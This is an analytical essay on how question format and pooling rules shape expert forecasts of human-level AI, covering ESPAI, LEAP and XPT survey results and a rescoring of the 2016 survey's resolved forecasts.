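Adamczewski's 50% date, 2073, is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI, 2047. Most of the difference comes from including FAOL. When he kept the two questions apart, his method gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) presented the reanalysis to a wider audience under a title that suggests a correction, but someone who thinks HLMI is the better question has little reason to replace 2047 with 2073.

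The effect of the pooling rule is clearest at the 80% date. Adding the later FAOL answers to the HLMI answers should delay the forecast, and under probability averaging the merged date would have to fall between the HLMI date of 2110 and the FAOL date of 2843. His merged date is 2103, earlier than either. Median pooling more than offset the delay because it gives no extra weight to extreme doubt. The merged forecast also looks more certain than the published ones, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL.

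The respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the individual curves, which Adamczewski shows around his median, runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The 95% confidence interval in the published graphs is much narrower because it only measures how precisely the sample determines the mean. It shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

A commenter on Grilo's post objected that a quarter of these experts are apparently certain of automation by 2103, and Grilo agreed that this was overconfident. Some respondents did write 100%, but much of the certainty probably comes from extending the curves to 2103, a year nobody was asked about, which can make a confident respondent look certain. In the fixed-years format, no more than about 15% of people gave HLMI a probability over 95% within 40 years, or FAOL one over 60% within 50. In the fixed-probabilities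 format, the highest probability on the form was 90%.

### Whether to merge the formats

The original reason for merging the two formats, given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was that nobody knew which was more accurate. If one format is roughly right and the other badly wrong, a date between them will be less wrong than the worse one. Merging also doubles the sample.

Adamczewski also makes a practical argument, mainly about HLMI and FAOL, that readers will remember one number and can choose whichever suits them if a survey offers several. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. He also notes that anyone who objects on principle to merging HLMI and FAOL should also object to merging the two question formats, which the organizers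 had done all along.

The best objection to the merged curve is that averaging probabilities treats disagreement as uncertainty about the world. The two groups were randomly assigned, so the 17 years between them reflect how people respond to questions, but the published curve spreads its probability over both groups' dates as if they had learned different things about AI. Adamczewski acknowledges a version of this worry when he writes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

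The merged date also depends on how many people received each format. An even split is a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that the true date lies halfway between the two formats' results. Asking everyone in one format would have moved the headline date to about 2040 or 2057, depending on the format. The published confidence interval doesn't include this variation because it is based on resampling respondents, not question formats.

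Grace and colleagues plot the separate curves in an appendix, and readers need them for comparisons with other surveys. For example, the published 50% date from the 2016 survey was 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040. But Müller and Bostrom asked only for years and took the median. In the 2016 survey, the median answer from respondents asked for years was 40 years, or 2056, which reduces the difference to 16 years. Some of the remaining difference presumably comes from ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI.

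## How the format effect and the pooling effect combine

Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 ESPAI used different mixes of question formats and different pooling rules to get their dates for HLMI. When two surveys differ in both ways, the effects can cancel and make the surveys seem to agree, or compound and make them seem to disagree more than their respondents do. The outcome depends on which pooling rule is used with which format, and on whether we compare the 10%, 50% or 90% dates.

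### Three forecasters in two formats

Dana, Eli and Fay have 50% dates 10, 20 and 90 years away, and so far they have answered both formats consistently. Suppose instead that the fixed-years format doubles all their waiting times. Dana still says the chance reaches 50% by year 10 when she is asked for years. When she is asked for probabilities, she gives only 29% by year 10 and doesn't reach 50% until year 20. Eli's 50% date in that format moves to year 40 and Fay's to year 180.

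An analyst can pool either set of answers by either rule, which gives four sets of dates:

| Format | Pooling rule | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Probability averaging | 2.9 | 22.8 | 158 |
| Fixed probabilities | Quantile averaging | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| Fixed years | Probability averaging | 5.8 | 45.5 | 316 |
| Fixed years | Quantile averaging | 12.2 | 80 | 266 |

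Suppose one survey of these people asks for years and averages the years, and another asks for probabilities and averages the probabilities. Although the format doubled every waiting time, the two surveys' 10% dates are 6.1 and 5.8 years away, and their 50% dates are 40 and 45.5 years away. From these dates, a reader would conclude that the format hardly matters. Only the 90% dates, at 133 and 316 years, are far apart.

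Asking for probabilities instead of years makes every date later. Averaging probabilities instead of years makes the 10% and 50% dates earlier, which nearly cancels the format effect, but makes the 90% date even later.

The reversal comes from the tails of the curves. After a century, Dana and Eli are almost certain that the event has happened, and nearly all the remaining doubt is Fay's. Averaging probabilities keeps a third of her doubt, so the pooled curve approaches 100% as slowly as hers does. In *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for two forecasts with unequal tails. The probability average has the heavier of the two tails, while the quantile average has a thinner one, under a condition that exponential curves meet. The gap between the two surveys therefore keeps growing at higher probabilities, and at 99%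 they would give 266 and 911 years.

The other two pairings have the opposite problem. If the survey that asks for years averages probabilities, and the survey that asks for probabilities averages years, their 50% dates are 22.8 and 80 years away, which differ by a factor of 3.5 even though both surveys asked the same three people.

If the format stretched waiting times by a factor of 1.76 instead of 2, the two surveys that average answers as given would have exactly the same 50% date, 40 years away, but their 90% dates would still be 133 and 278 years away. Matching 50% dates are therefore weak evidence that two groups of respondents hold the same views, or that the format had no effect on their answers.

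### Why the factors multiply

If a format multiplies every waiting time by s, each forecaster's curve changes from Fᵢ(t) to Fᵢ(t/s), and each of her dates changes from Qᵢ(p) to s × Qᵢ(p). Averaging gives

mean of Fᵢ(t/s) = F̄(t/s)

mean of s × Qᵢ(p) = s × Q̄(p)

Both pooled curves are the old ones stretched by a factor of s along the time axis. In the example, the mean probabilities in the fixed-years format are 29% for year 20 and 46% for year 40, the same as for years 10 and 20 before the doubling.

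The format factor is therefore the same under both rules, and the ratio between the rules is the same in both formats. Every gap in the table of dates is a product or a quotient of the two:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: fixed years ÷ fixed probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pooling: quantile averaging ÷ probability averaging | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.84 |
| Fixed years with quantile averaging ÷ fixed probabilities with probability averaging | 4.19 | 3.51 | 1.68 |
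| Fixed years with probability averaging ÷ fixed probabilities with quantile averaging | 0.95 | 1.14 | 2.38 |

Median pooling behaves the same way, because stretching everyone's dates equally doesn't change who is in the middle. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several more elaborate rules that average the probabilities and then transform the result. These rules also behave this way if the transformation stays fixed, because the result then depends only on the average.

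The mean waiting time would isolate the format effect because, as Lichtendahl and colleagues showed, both ways of averaging give the same mean. The pooled mean is 57.7 years in one format and 115.4 in the other. But in a real survey, the mean depends heavily on the few people who give enormous numbers.

A format could also delay every date by a fixed number of years instead of multiplying the time until it. Under both averaging rules, the pooled date would then move by the same number of years, so the format and pooling effects would add together. With a ten-year delay, the 50% dates would be 32.8 years away under probability averaging and 50 under quantile averaging. The gap between them would stay at 17 years, while their ratio would fall from 1.76 to 1.53.

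### When the format doesn't stretch everything equally

The surveys of narrow tasks suggested that asking for probabilities can make curves flatter instead of moving them later. Suppose the fixed-years format doesn't change each person's 50% date, m years away, but changes every other waiting time from t to t²/m years. Dates before the 50% date then move closer, and dates after it move further away. Dana's 10%, 50% and 90% dates go from 1.5, 10 and 33 years away to 0.2, 10 and 110.

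| Pooling rule | Curves | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | Original | 2.9 | 22.8 | 158 |
| Probability averaging | Flattened | 0.5 | 24.4 | 385 |
| Quantile averaging | Original | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| Quantile averaging | Flattened | 0.9 | 40 | 441 |

The size of the format effect now depends on the averaging method. The format multiplies the 90% date by 2.4 under probability averaging and by 3.3 under quantile averaging. The pooling effect at 90% also changes direction, with quantile averaging now giving the later date.

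Under probability averaging, flattening also makes the group's 50% date later, although it doesn't change anyone's own 50% date. In year 23, it lowers Dana's and Eli's probabilities by slightly more than it raises Fay's, so the average takes longer to reach 50%.

The format may also affect some people more than others. Here are the pooled 50% dates if it doubles the waiting times of only one forecaster:

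| Whose waiting times double | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging | Median pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 22.8 | 40 | 20 |
| Dana's | 30.0 | 43.3 | 20 |
| Eli's | 30.5 | 46.7 | 40 |
| Fay's | 25.2 | 70 | 20 |
| Everyone's | 45.5 | 80 | 40 |

Doubling Fay's dates changes the quantile average more than doubling anyone else's, because it adds the most years. It changes the probability average the least, because she originally gave the event only a 16% chance by year 23. Median pooling uses only Eli's answer.

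If the format changes only Fay's answers, the survey that averages years gives 40 and the survey that averages probabilities gives 25. The second survey gives the earlier date even though its format made Fay's dates later and left everyone else's unchanged.

Real forecasts provide some evidence of such an interaction, though it concerns accuracy rather than dates. *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* (Han and Budescu, 2019) reanalyzed Budescu and Du's stock forecasts, in which each student gave both probabilities and price ranges. The two kinds of answer need different scores, so Han and Budescu ranked each pooled forecast against the individual students' scores for the same kind of answer. When they took the mean of 32 students' answers, the pooled forecast did at least as well as 68% to 93% of individuals, depending on the kind of question. With medians, the range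 was 82% to 90%. Part of the variation comes from the scoring rule, which penalizes width more heavily in 50% ranges than in 90% ranges, but the same rule was used for means and medians.

### What merging the formats does

Averaging the probabilities from the three original curves and the three doubled ones together, as ESPAI's organizers do with their two formats, gives a 50% date 32.2 years away. In that year, the original curves average 59.5% and the doubled ones 40.5%.

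The merged date, 32.2, is earlier than 34.1, the midpoint of 22.8 and 45.5, and matches their geometric mean, √(22.8 × 45.5), to one decimal place. Doubling every date moves the pooled curve sideways on a logarithmic time axis without changing its shape. If the curve is roughly straight around 50%, the average of the original and doubled curves crosses 50% halfway between their 50% dates on that axis, which is the geometric mean of those dates.

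The approximation also works for the surveys. For 2023, the geometric mean of 17 and 34 years is 24.0, and the published figure is 24. For 2022, the geometric mean of 29 and 46 years is 36.5, and the published figure is 37.

Merging therefore doesn't remove the format effect. With a format factor of 2, the merged date is about 1.4 times as far away as the fixed-probabilities date. The format alone should create a gap of about that size between ESPAI and a survey that asked only for years, even if both average probabilities.

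### Splitting the 2023 dates into factors

Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format, averaging probabilities in both. Adamczewski reports medians of 20 and 40 years for the same formats. Switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years doubles the estimate under either rule, and using the median instead of the probability average multiplies it by about 1.18 in either format. Together, the two changes multiply the estimate by about 2.35, from 17 to 40 years, which is the widest gap. On a logarithmic scale, the format accounts for about four fifths of that gap.

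The pooling factor of 1.18 is less reliable than the format factor. The 17 and 34 years come from fitted curves and the 20 and 40 years from raw answers, so the ratio between them includes any effect of the fitting. In the fixed-years format, the raw mean probabilities cross 50% at about 35 years, and using them instead of the fitted curve would make the pooling factor 1.13. Respondents also prefer round numbers, so a median is more likely to be 20 than 18 or 19. The mismatch between fitted and raw figures doesn't affect the format factor, which compares fitted dates with fitted dates and raw medians with raw medians.

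In the survey, median pooling gives a later 50% date than mean pooling, whereas for Dana, Eli and Fay it gave an earlier one. The people who gave high probabilities in the survey pull the mean up, and for year 40 the fixed-years group had a mean of 54.6% and a median of 50%. In the example, Fay's low probability pulls the mean down.

Adamczewski also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, which offer a rough check on how uniform the doubling is. The counting argument that makes median years and median probabilities comparable also works for other percentiles. If 15% of people reach a probability of 50% by year 10, then 15% give year 10 a probability of at least 50%.

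| Position in the group | Format | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: about 15% give earlier dates | Fixed probabilities | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| | Fixed years | Under 10 | 10 | 20 to 40 |
| Middle | Fixed probabilities | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| | Fixed years | 10 | 40 | Over 40 |
| Late: about 15% give later dates | Fixed probabilities | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| | Fixed years | 40 | Over 40 | Over 40 |

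Four pairs of dates can be compared directly. The ratio is 2 in three of them and about 1.4 in the fourth, which is for the early group's 50% date. These ratios are approximate because so many answers are round numbers, but a uniform doubling seems to describe the middle and late respondents fairly well. The format may affect the most optimistic respondents less.

In the same data, asking for years and taking the median happens to give almost the same 10% date for HLMI as asking for probabilities and taking the mean. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median 10% date is 5 years away. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability for year 10 is 18.3%, and if it rises in a straight line from zero, it reaches 10% after about 5.5 years. The 50% dates are further apart, at 20 years for the first method and 34 years for the second.

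### When pooling matters more than the format

If everyone in a group had the same curve, all three pooling rules would produce that curve, and only the question format could change the date. The more people disagree, the more the choice of rule matters.

Changing Fay's 50% date shows how quickly the pooling effect can grow:

| Fay's 50% date | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging | Ratio |
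|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 22.8 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 900 | 28.1 | 310 | 11 |

The ratio passes 2, the size of the format effect, when Fay's date is about 112 years away. Surveys of AI researchers include far more extreme answers. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, about 77 times the 17 years from probability averaging, which makes a format factor of 2 negligible by comparison. The format matters more for the HLMI dates only if the analyst chooses between medians and averaged probabilities, both of which limit the influence of extreme answers.

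Even between those two rules, the choice of pooling can matter more than the format at low probabilities. For FAOL, the mean chance in the fixed-years format is 6.0% within 10 years and 12.3% within 20, so it passes 10% after about 16 years. The median doesn't reach 10% until year 50. Choosing the median over the mean thus multiplies the time to reach 10% by about 3. People asked for years gave a median of 40 years, so the format changes the median time by a factor of only 1.25.

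For retail salespeople, the question format makes a bigger difference than most of the disagreement among people given the same format. In 2023, the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance of automation within 20 years. Among respondents asked for the year count at a 50% chance, 20 years was the 85th percentile, so the median view in the probability format would have been among the more sceptical ones in the years format.

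## What resolved forecasts say about accuracy

The 2016 survey averaged the two formats because its organizers did not know which was more accurate. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so their ten-year forecasts for narrow tasks came due in the spring of 2026. On the tasks with a clear outcome, researchers asked for years were more accurate than those asked for probabilities. But AI advanced quickly over that decade, which would have favored whichever format gave earlier dates.

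### Two scores for one event

One of the 2016 tasks was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km city race. The probability group gave a median chance of 30% that this would be feasible by year 10. If it is feasible by then, the forecast's Brier score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and if it isn't, the score is 0.09.

The years group gave 5, 10 and 20 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. If the robot wins in year 10, the quantile losses are 0.5, 0 and 1 year. These losses are in years, so they can't be compared with 0.49, which is a squared probability. Calculating quantile loss also requires an arrival date for every task, and many tasks don't have one yet. Dropping those tasks would leave only the ones that arrived soon, which would make early forecasts look more accurate than they are.

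A simpler method is to read the years group's curve at year 10 and give both groups a Brier score. For the race, this takes no curve-fitting, because the years group gave year 10 as the point where the chance reaches 50%. That group's score is 0.25 whether or not the robot can win by then.

A fair comparison also has to include the tasks that AI failed to do, and the scorer should choose how to fill in missing years before seeing whom each method favors.

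The outcomes are harder to judge than the forecasts because the survey asked whether a leading lab could do each task within a year, not whether any lab had done it. A success suggests that the task was feasible some months earlier, but if no lab has succeeded, that may only mean that nobody tried.

### The 2023 scorings

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) scored forecasts for all 32 tasks, but only in the fixed-probabilities format, because none of the years in the fixed-years format had arrived. Levermore wrote 6.5 years after the survey and subtracted one year for the feasibility test, so he read the forecasts at year 5.5. He judged that AI had achieved 10 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts.

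The Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Levermore also tried stretching and shrinking all the dates. Both made the score worse, which he took as a sign that the experts had the overall pace about right.

Much of that result comes from how he filled in the missing years. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability the group had named. A task with a 10% chance at year 5 and a 50% chance at year 10 counted as 10% at year 5.5. Joining the answers with straight lines instead, and counting anything past the 90% date as 90%, gives much smaller differences:

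| Dates used | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With straight lines, forecasts that put the tasks 50% further into the future would have scored almost as well as the real ones, so the outcomes known by early 2023 were barely enough to tell the two apart.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared the years group's 50% dates with the years in which he thought AI had reached each milestone. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example is the high-school history essay. The experts' 50% date for it was 2023, and he thought AI could write one that year.

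That match depends on the question format. The years group's median was 7 years, or 2023. The probability group didn't reach 50% until year 20, or 2036. The survey's published forecast, which pooled both formats, was 2026. If Alexander had started from that figure, he would have found a three-year error.

His count also came too soon to be balanced. The years group had forecast exactly ten years for 15 tasks. By 2023, AI had done six of these, so those forecasts counted as too late. The other nine forecasts weren't due yet, so none could count as too early.

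Alexander was much less impressed by the 2022 survey. Nine of its milestones had happened by the time he wrote, all before the experts' 50% dates and eight before their 10% dates. Some had happened before the survey went out. For example, an AI beat professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027.

He suspects that people name a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever the current year is. In the six years between the two surveys, the median task's predicted date moved about three years later. It would have moved six years if people had kept to the same distance, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. If he is right, the 2016 dates were accurate partly by luck, so their accuracy is a poor reason to prefer the format that produced them.

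### Would the other format have done worse?

One reader of Levermore's analysis suggested scoring the fixed-years answers too, by assuming that each task's chance of becoming feasible stays the same from year to year. The reader expected a worse score because that format tends to give later dates. Levermore doubted that it does, because he had compared ten tasks at year 10 and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. The fixed-years answers are later for a larger share of the full set of 32 tasks, but neither he nor the reader calculated the score.

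This comparison is easy to make with the medians that AI Impacts published and Levermore's list of achievements. If a group gives a probability P by year 10, a constant yearly chance implies a probability of 1 − (1 − P)^0.55 by year 5.5. If the group asked for years gives a 50% date of m years, the same assumption implies a probability of 1 − 2^(−5.5/m) by year 5.5. The table also shows the results if the history essay counts as achieved.

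| Assumption about missing years | History essay | Years group | Probability group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | Not achieved | 0.216 | 0.201 |
| Constant yearly chance | Not achieved | 0.203 | 0.200 |
| Straight lines | Achieved | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Constant yearly chance | Achieved | 0.208 | 0.222 |

The probability group did slightly better when scored on Levermore's judgments. AI had not yet done 22 of the 32 tasks, and more cautious forecasts scored better on those. For instance, the probability group had been less confident about phone banking, which Levermore marked as not achieved.

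Changing the verdict on one essay removes or reverses that lead, and readers disputed that verdict more than any other. One reader asked ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and sent it to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a good pass but not a high grade. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4, released soon after his analysis, met the standard.

### Ten years on

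Levermore expected to update his scores after a year, but no one seems to have published a later scoring of the full list. A partial update is possible because Levermore and Alexander agreed on ten achievements, both came to accept the essay, and two more tasks have had clear results since then.

The first is the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's theorem prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, eight of them within the exam time, with proofs that a computer can check. The other four took a few more days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* lists the top human score as 110 points. At ten points a problem, eight solutions would earn 80, so the prover was behind the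 best human when time ran out. But the survey's test gives a well-resourced lab up to a year, and the prover needed only a few more days to solve the rest.

The second is the race. In 2025, only six of the 21 humanoid robots that entered a half-marathon in Beijing finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). In April 2026, a robot navigating by itself won the same event in 50:26, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The human record is 57:20. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run it, though a half-marathon isn't a 5 km race. The result came a few weeks before the ten-year mark.

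That makes 13 tasks that were feasible by year 10:

| Task | Chance by year 10, years group | Chance by year 10, probability group |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | At least 90% | 70% |
| Group unfamiliar images into classes | At least 90% | 50% |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 90% | 50% |
| Answer factoid questions | 90% | 50% |
| Write a history essay | 50% to 90% | 25% |
| Make a video from a new angle | 50% | 50% |
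| Transcribe noisy speech | 50% | 65% |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | 50% |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 50% | 40% |
| Explain moves in computer games | 50% | 30% |
| Win a 5 km race as a robot | 50% | 30% |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Under 10% | 5% |

The years group was more confident on nine of these tasks, equally confident on three and less confident only on transcription. For the Putnam, it named year 15 for a 10% chance, which linear interpolation converts to about 7% by year 10. With the essay estimated the same way and 90% used for the first two rows, the average Brier score is 0.21 for the years group and 0.35 for the probability group.

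Both groups were badly wrong about the Putnam. Their Brier scores at year 10 are almost the same, but their 50% dates were 35 and 50 years away, so quantile loss would separate them more clearly.

A list of successes can't settle the matter, however, because someone who had said 100% to everything would have scored perfectly on it. The other 19 tasks need verdicts too. They include folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and writing a song that could reach the American Top 40. The same calculation gives these scores for all 32 tasks in the two extreme cases:

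| Outcome of the other 19 tasks | Years group | Probability group |
|---|---|---|
| None feasible by year 10 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| All feasible by year 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The probability group did better only if very few of the 19 tasks were feasible. The years group would be ahead if just two were feasible: phone banking, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training. Given how capable AI was by 2026, the years group probably did better overall.

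Some of these verdicts will stay disputed. For example, the survey asked for a novel good enough to make the New York Times bestseller list, but the list is based on sales. The years group gave this a 10% chance by year 10, and the probability group gave it 1%. If the novel is feasible, they score 0.81 and 0.98, and if it isn't, both score close to zero. The forecasts for proving publishable theorems were similar, at 10% and 5%, and that task requires the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

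### Many milestones with one cause

The 32 tasks are closer to a handful of independent tests of the two formats than to 32, because the same growth in computing power, data and research effort drove progress on most of them. For example, Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT with five new milestones at once.

Suppose that the error on each task has the same correlation ρ with the error on every other. An average over n tasks is then about as informative as an average over this many independent ones:

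n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, 32 tasks provide about as much evidence as two independent tasks. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises that to only four or five. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it is surely well above zero.

The score depends as much on how fast AI progressed over the decade as on the quality of the question. If AI research had stalled in 2017, the same respondents would have given the same answers, but the group asked for probabilities would now look more accurate.

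Accuracy on resolved forecasts also doesn't show which format reports people's beliefs more faithfully. A researcher might think a robot will win the race in 20 years, but the way the question is asked leads her to write 10. If the robot wins in year 10, her answer is accurate only because the question misreported her view in a way that happened to cancel her mistake. A question that recorded her view faithfully would have scored worse. The misreporting question was more useful to someone who wants a good date, but there is no reason to expect its errors to cancel hers again.

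Comparing the order of the tasks instead of their dates removes some of the shared cause, because the order stays the same if everything arrives twice as fast as expected. Each task that Levermore marked as achieved in 2023 can be paired with each one that he didn't. A pair is in the right order if the group expected the achieved task sooner, and a tie counts as half. The years group's 50% dates put 61% of the pairs in the right order, and the probability group's answers for year 10 put 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the essay counts as achieved, the figures are 63% and 67%.

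This is weak evidence in the opposite direction from the 2026 scores. Nearly half of the years group's dates were exactly ten years, which creates many ties, and some tasks had only a dozen or so answers in one format. Still, the probability group may have judged better which tasks were easier, while being too cautious about all of them.

Grace and colleagues argue that if a small change in a question's format moves the answers so much, even the average answer to either version is unlikely to be an accurate guide. The 2022 results support this argument, since researchers in the same field did far worse than the 2016 panel on nearly the same questions.

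### Pooling rules and repeated forecasts

Evidence on the pooling rules comes mainly from other fields. Quantile averaging did better than probability averaging on the economic forecasts that Lichtendahl and colleagues tested, but economists forecast growth and inflation repeatedly. Over a long series, the outcome can fall between the forecasters' estimates many times, and quantile averaging gains most when it does. HLMI will arrive at most once, and some forecasters think it never will, a view with no equivalent in growth forecasts.

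## How current forecasting panels ask and pool

Forecasters who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive have no good answer to a question that asks only for a date. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, split the question in two. It asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was before 2100 and then, supposing it arrived, in what year. The resulting date of 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives, which readers can easily miss.

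### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The question went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) also take part. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

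LEAP uses both formats, but for different questions. For an event, such as AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, panelists give the probability that it will happen by each of several years. For a quantity, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The headline figure is normally the median of the experts' answers. When the answers are probabilities that have to add up to 100%, the organizers use means, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

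Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each person's values and average the probabilities, but only to describe the spread. For work hours in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%. In the averaged curve, those percentiles are 7.3% and 34.6%, a range over 40% wider. The extra width comes from disagreement between experts, which accounts for 47% of the variance on this question. They warn that the averaged curve may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

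### What the date 2050 means

The AGI question appeared in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

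The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement this century, so it is not a 50% date in the usual sense. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between those points, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since the product of two medians need not be the median of the experts' own products, but the condition seems to make the date about seven years earlier. The report's heading includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a reader could easily miss the condition.

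The question format may matter more. LEAP's panelists named years for fixed probabilities, the format that gave earlier dates in ESPAI, and no comparison group gave probabilities for fixed years. If asking for probabilities by fixed years doubled LEAP's waiting times, as it did ESPAI's in 2023, the conditional date would move from 24 years away to 48, or 2074. The effect could well be smaller here, because LEAP pays its experts and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Pooling probably matters less, since the median in ESPAI was about 18% further away than the probability average, which would amount to about four years here.

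We can therefore conclude little from the closeness of 2050 to ESPAI's 2047. ESPAI's definition of HLMI includes physical tasks, and its date assumes that science continues without major disruption, but not that HLMI ever arrives. Its organizers also combine both question formats and average probabilities.

The same survey asked about one benchmark in two ways. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert takes to do the longest software tasks that a model completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Panelists forecast both the record at the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours.

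| Median forecast | Record at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agree about the end of 2026. If the record kept growing at the rate their answers imply, it would reach eight hours in late 2027 for all three. The superforecasters gave a date close to that, but the public's was almost a decade later. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow down, but the groups seem to disagree about AI much more if you see only their dates than if you see only their hours.

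### A share of votes is not a probability

Another LEAP question, disputed in late 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the first version of the report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability. But panelists had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, as Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

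The probability and the expected share can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 20% would choose it if it didn't. She should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argues that many respondents probably answered the simpler question about probability, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

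The institute corrected the wording. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's votes because they can score such forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence and doesn't depend on this question. The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's verdict, but asks for the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities.

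Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the answers depended heavily on the response format. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other rare events. One of the LEAP report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that this problem is specific to very low probabilities and that LEAP is running its own tests of wording and response format.

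### Both formats in one tournament

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and some AI milestones. They gave probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100 for one milestone, and a median date and a 90% interval for another. Because the milestones differ, the tournament doesn't directly offer the comparison that LEAP lacks. The medians come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), and the third column of dates below comes from joining the probabilities with straight lines.

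| Group | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Implied 50% date for AGI | Stated date for "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2077 | 2060 |
| All experts | 45.5% | 85% | 2056 | 2046 |
| AI experts | 46% | 87% | 2055 | 2046 |

In every group, the probabilities imply a later date than the years given directly. The superforecasters' gap is 17 years, the same as ESPAI's in 2023. The pooling rule can't be the cause, because both sets of figures are medians. The superforecasters' two forecasts also resemble ESPAI's in agreeing early and separating later. Their probability of AGI reaches 5% in about 2034, and their 90% interval for advanced AI starts in 2035.

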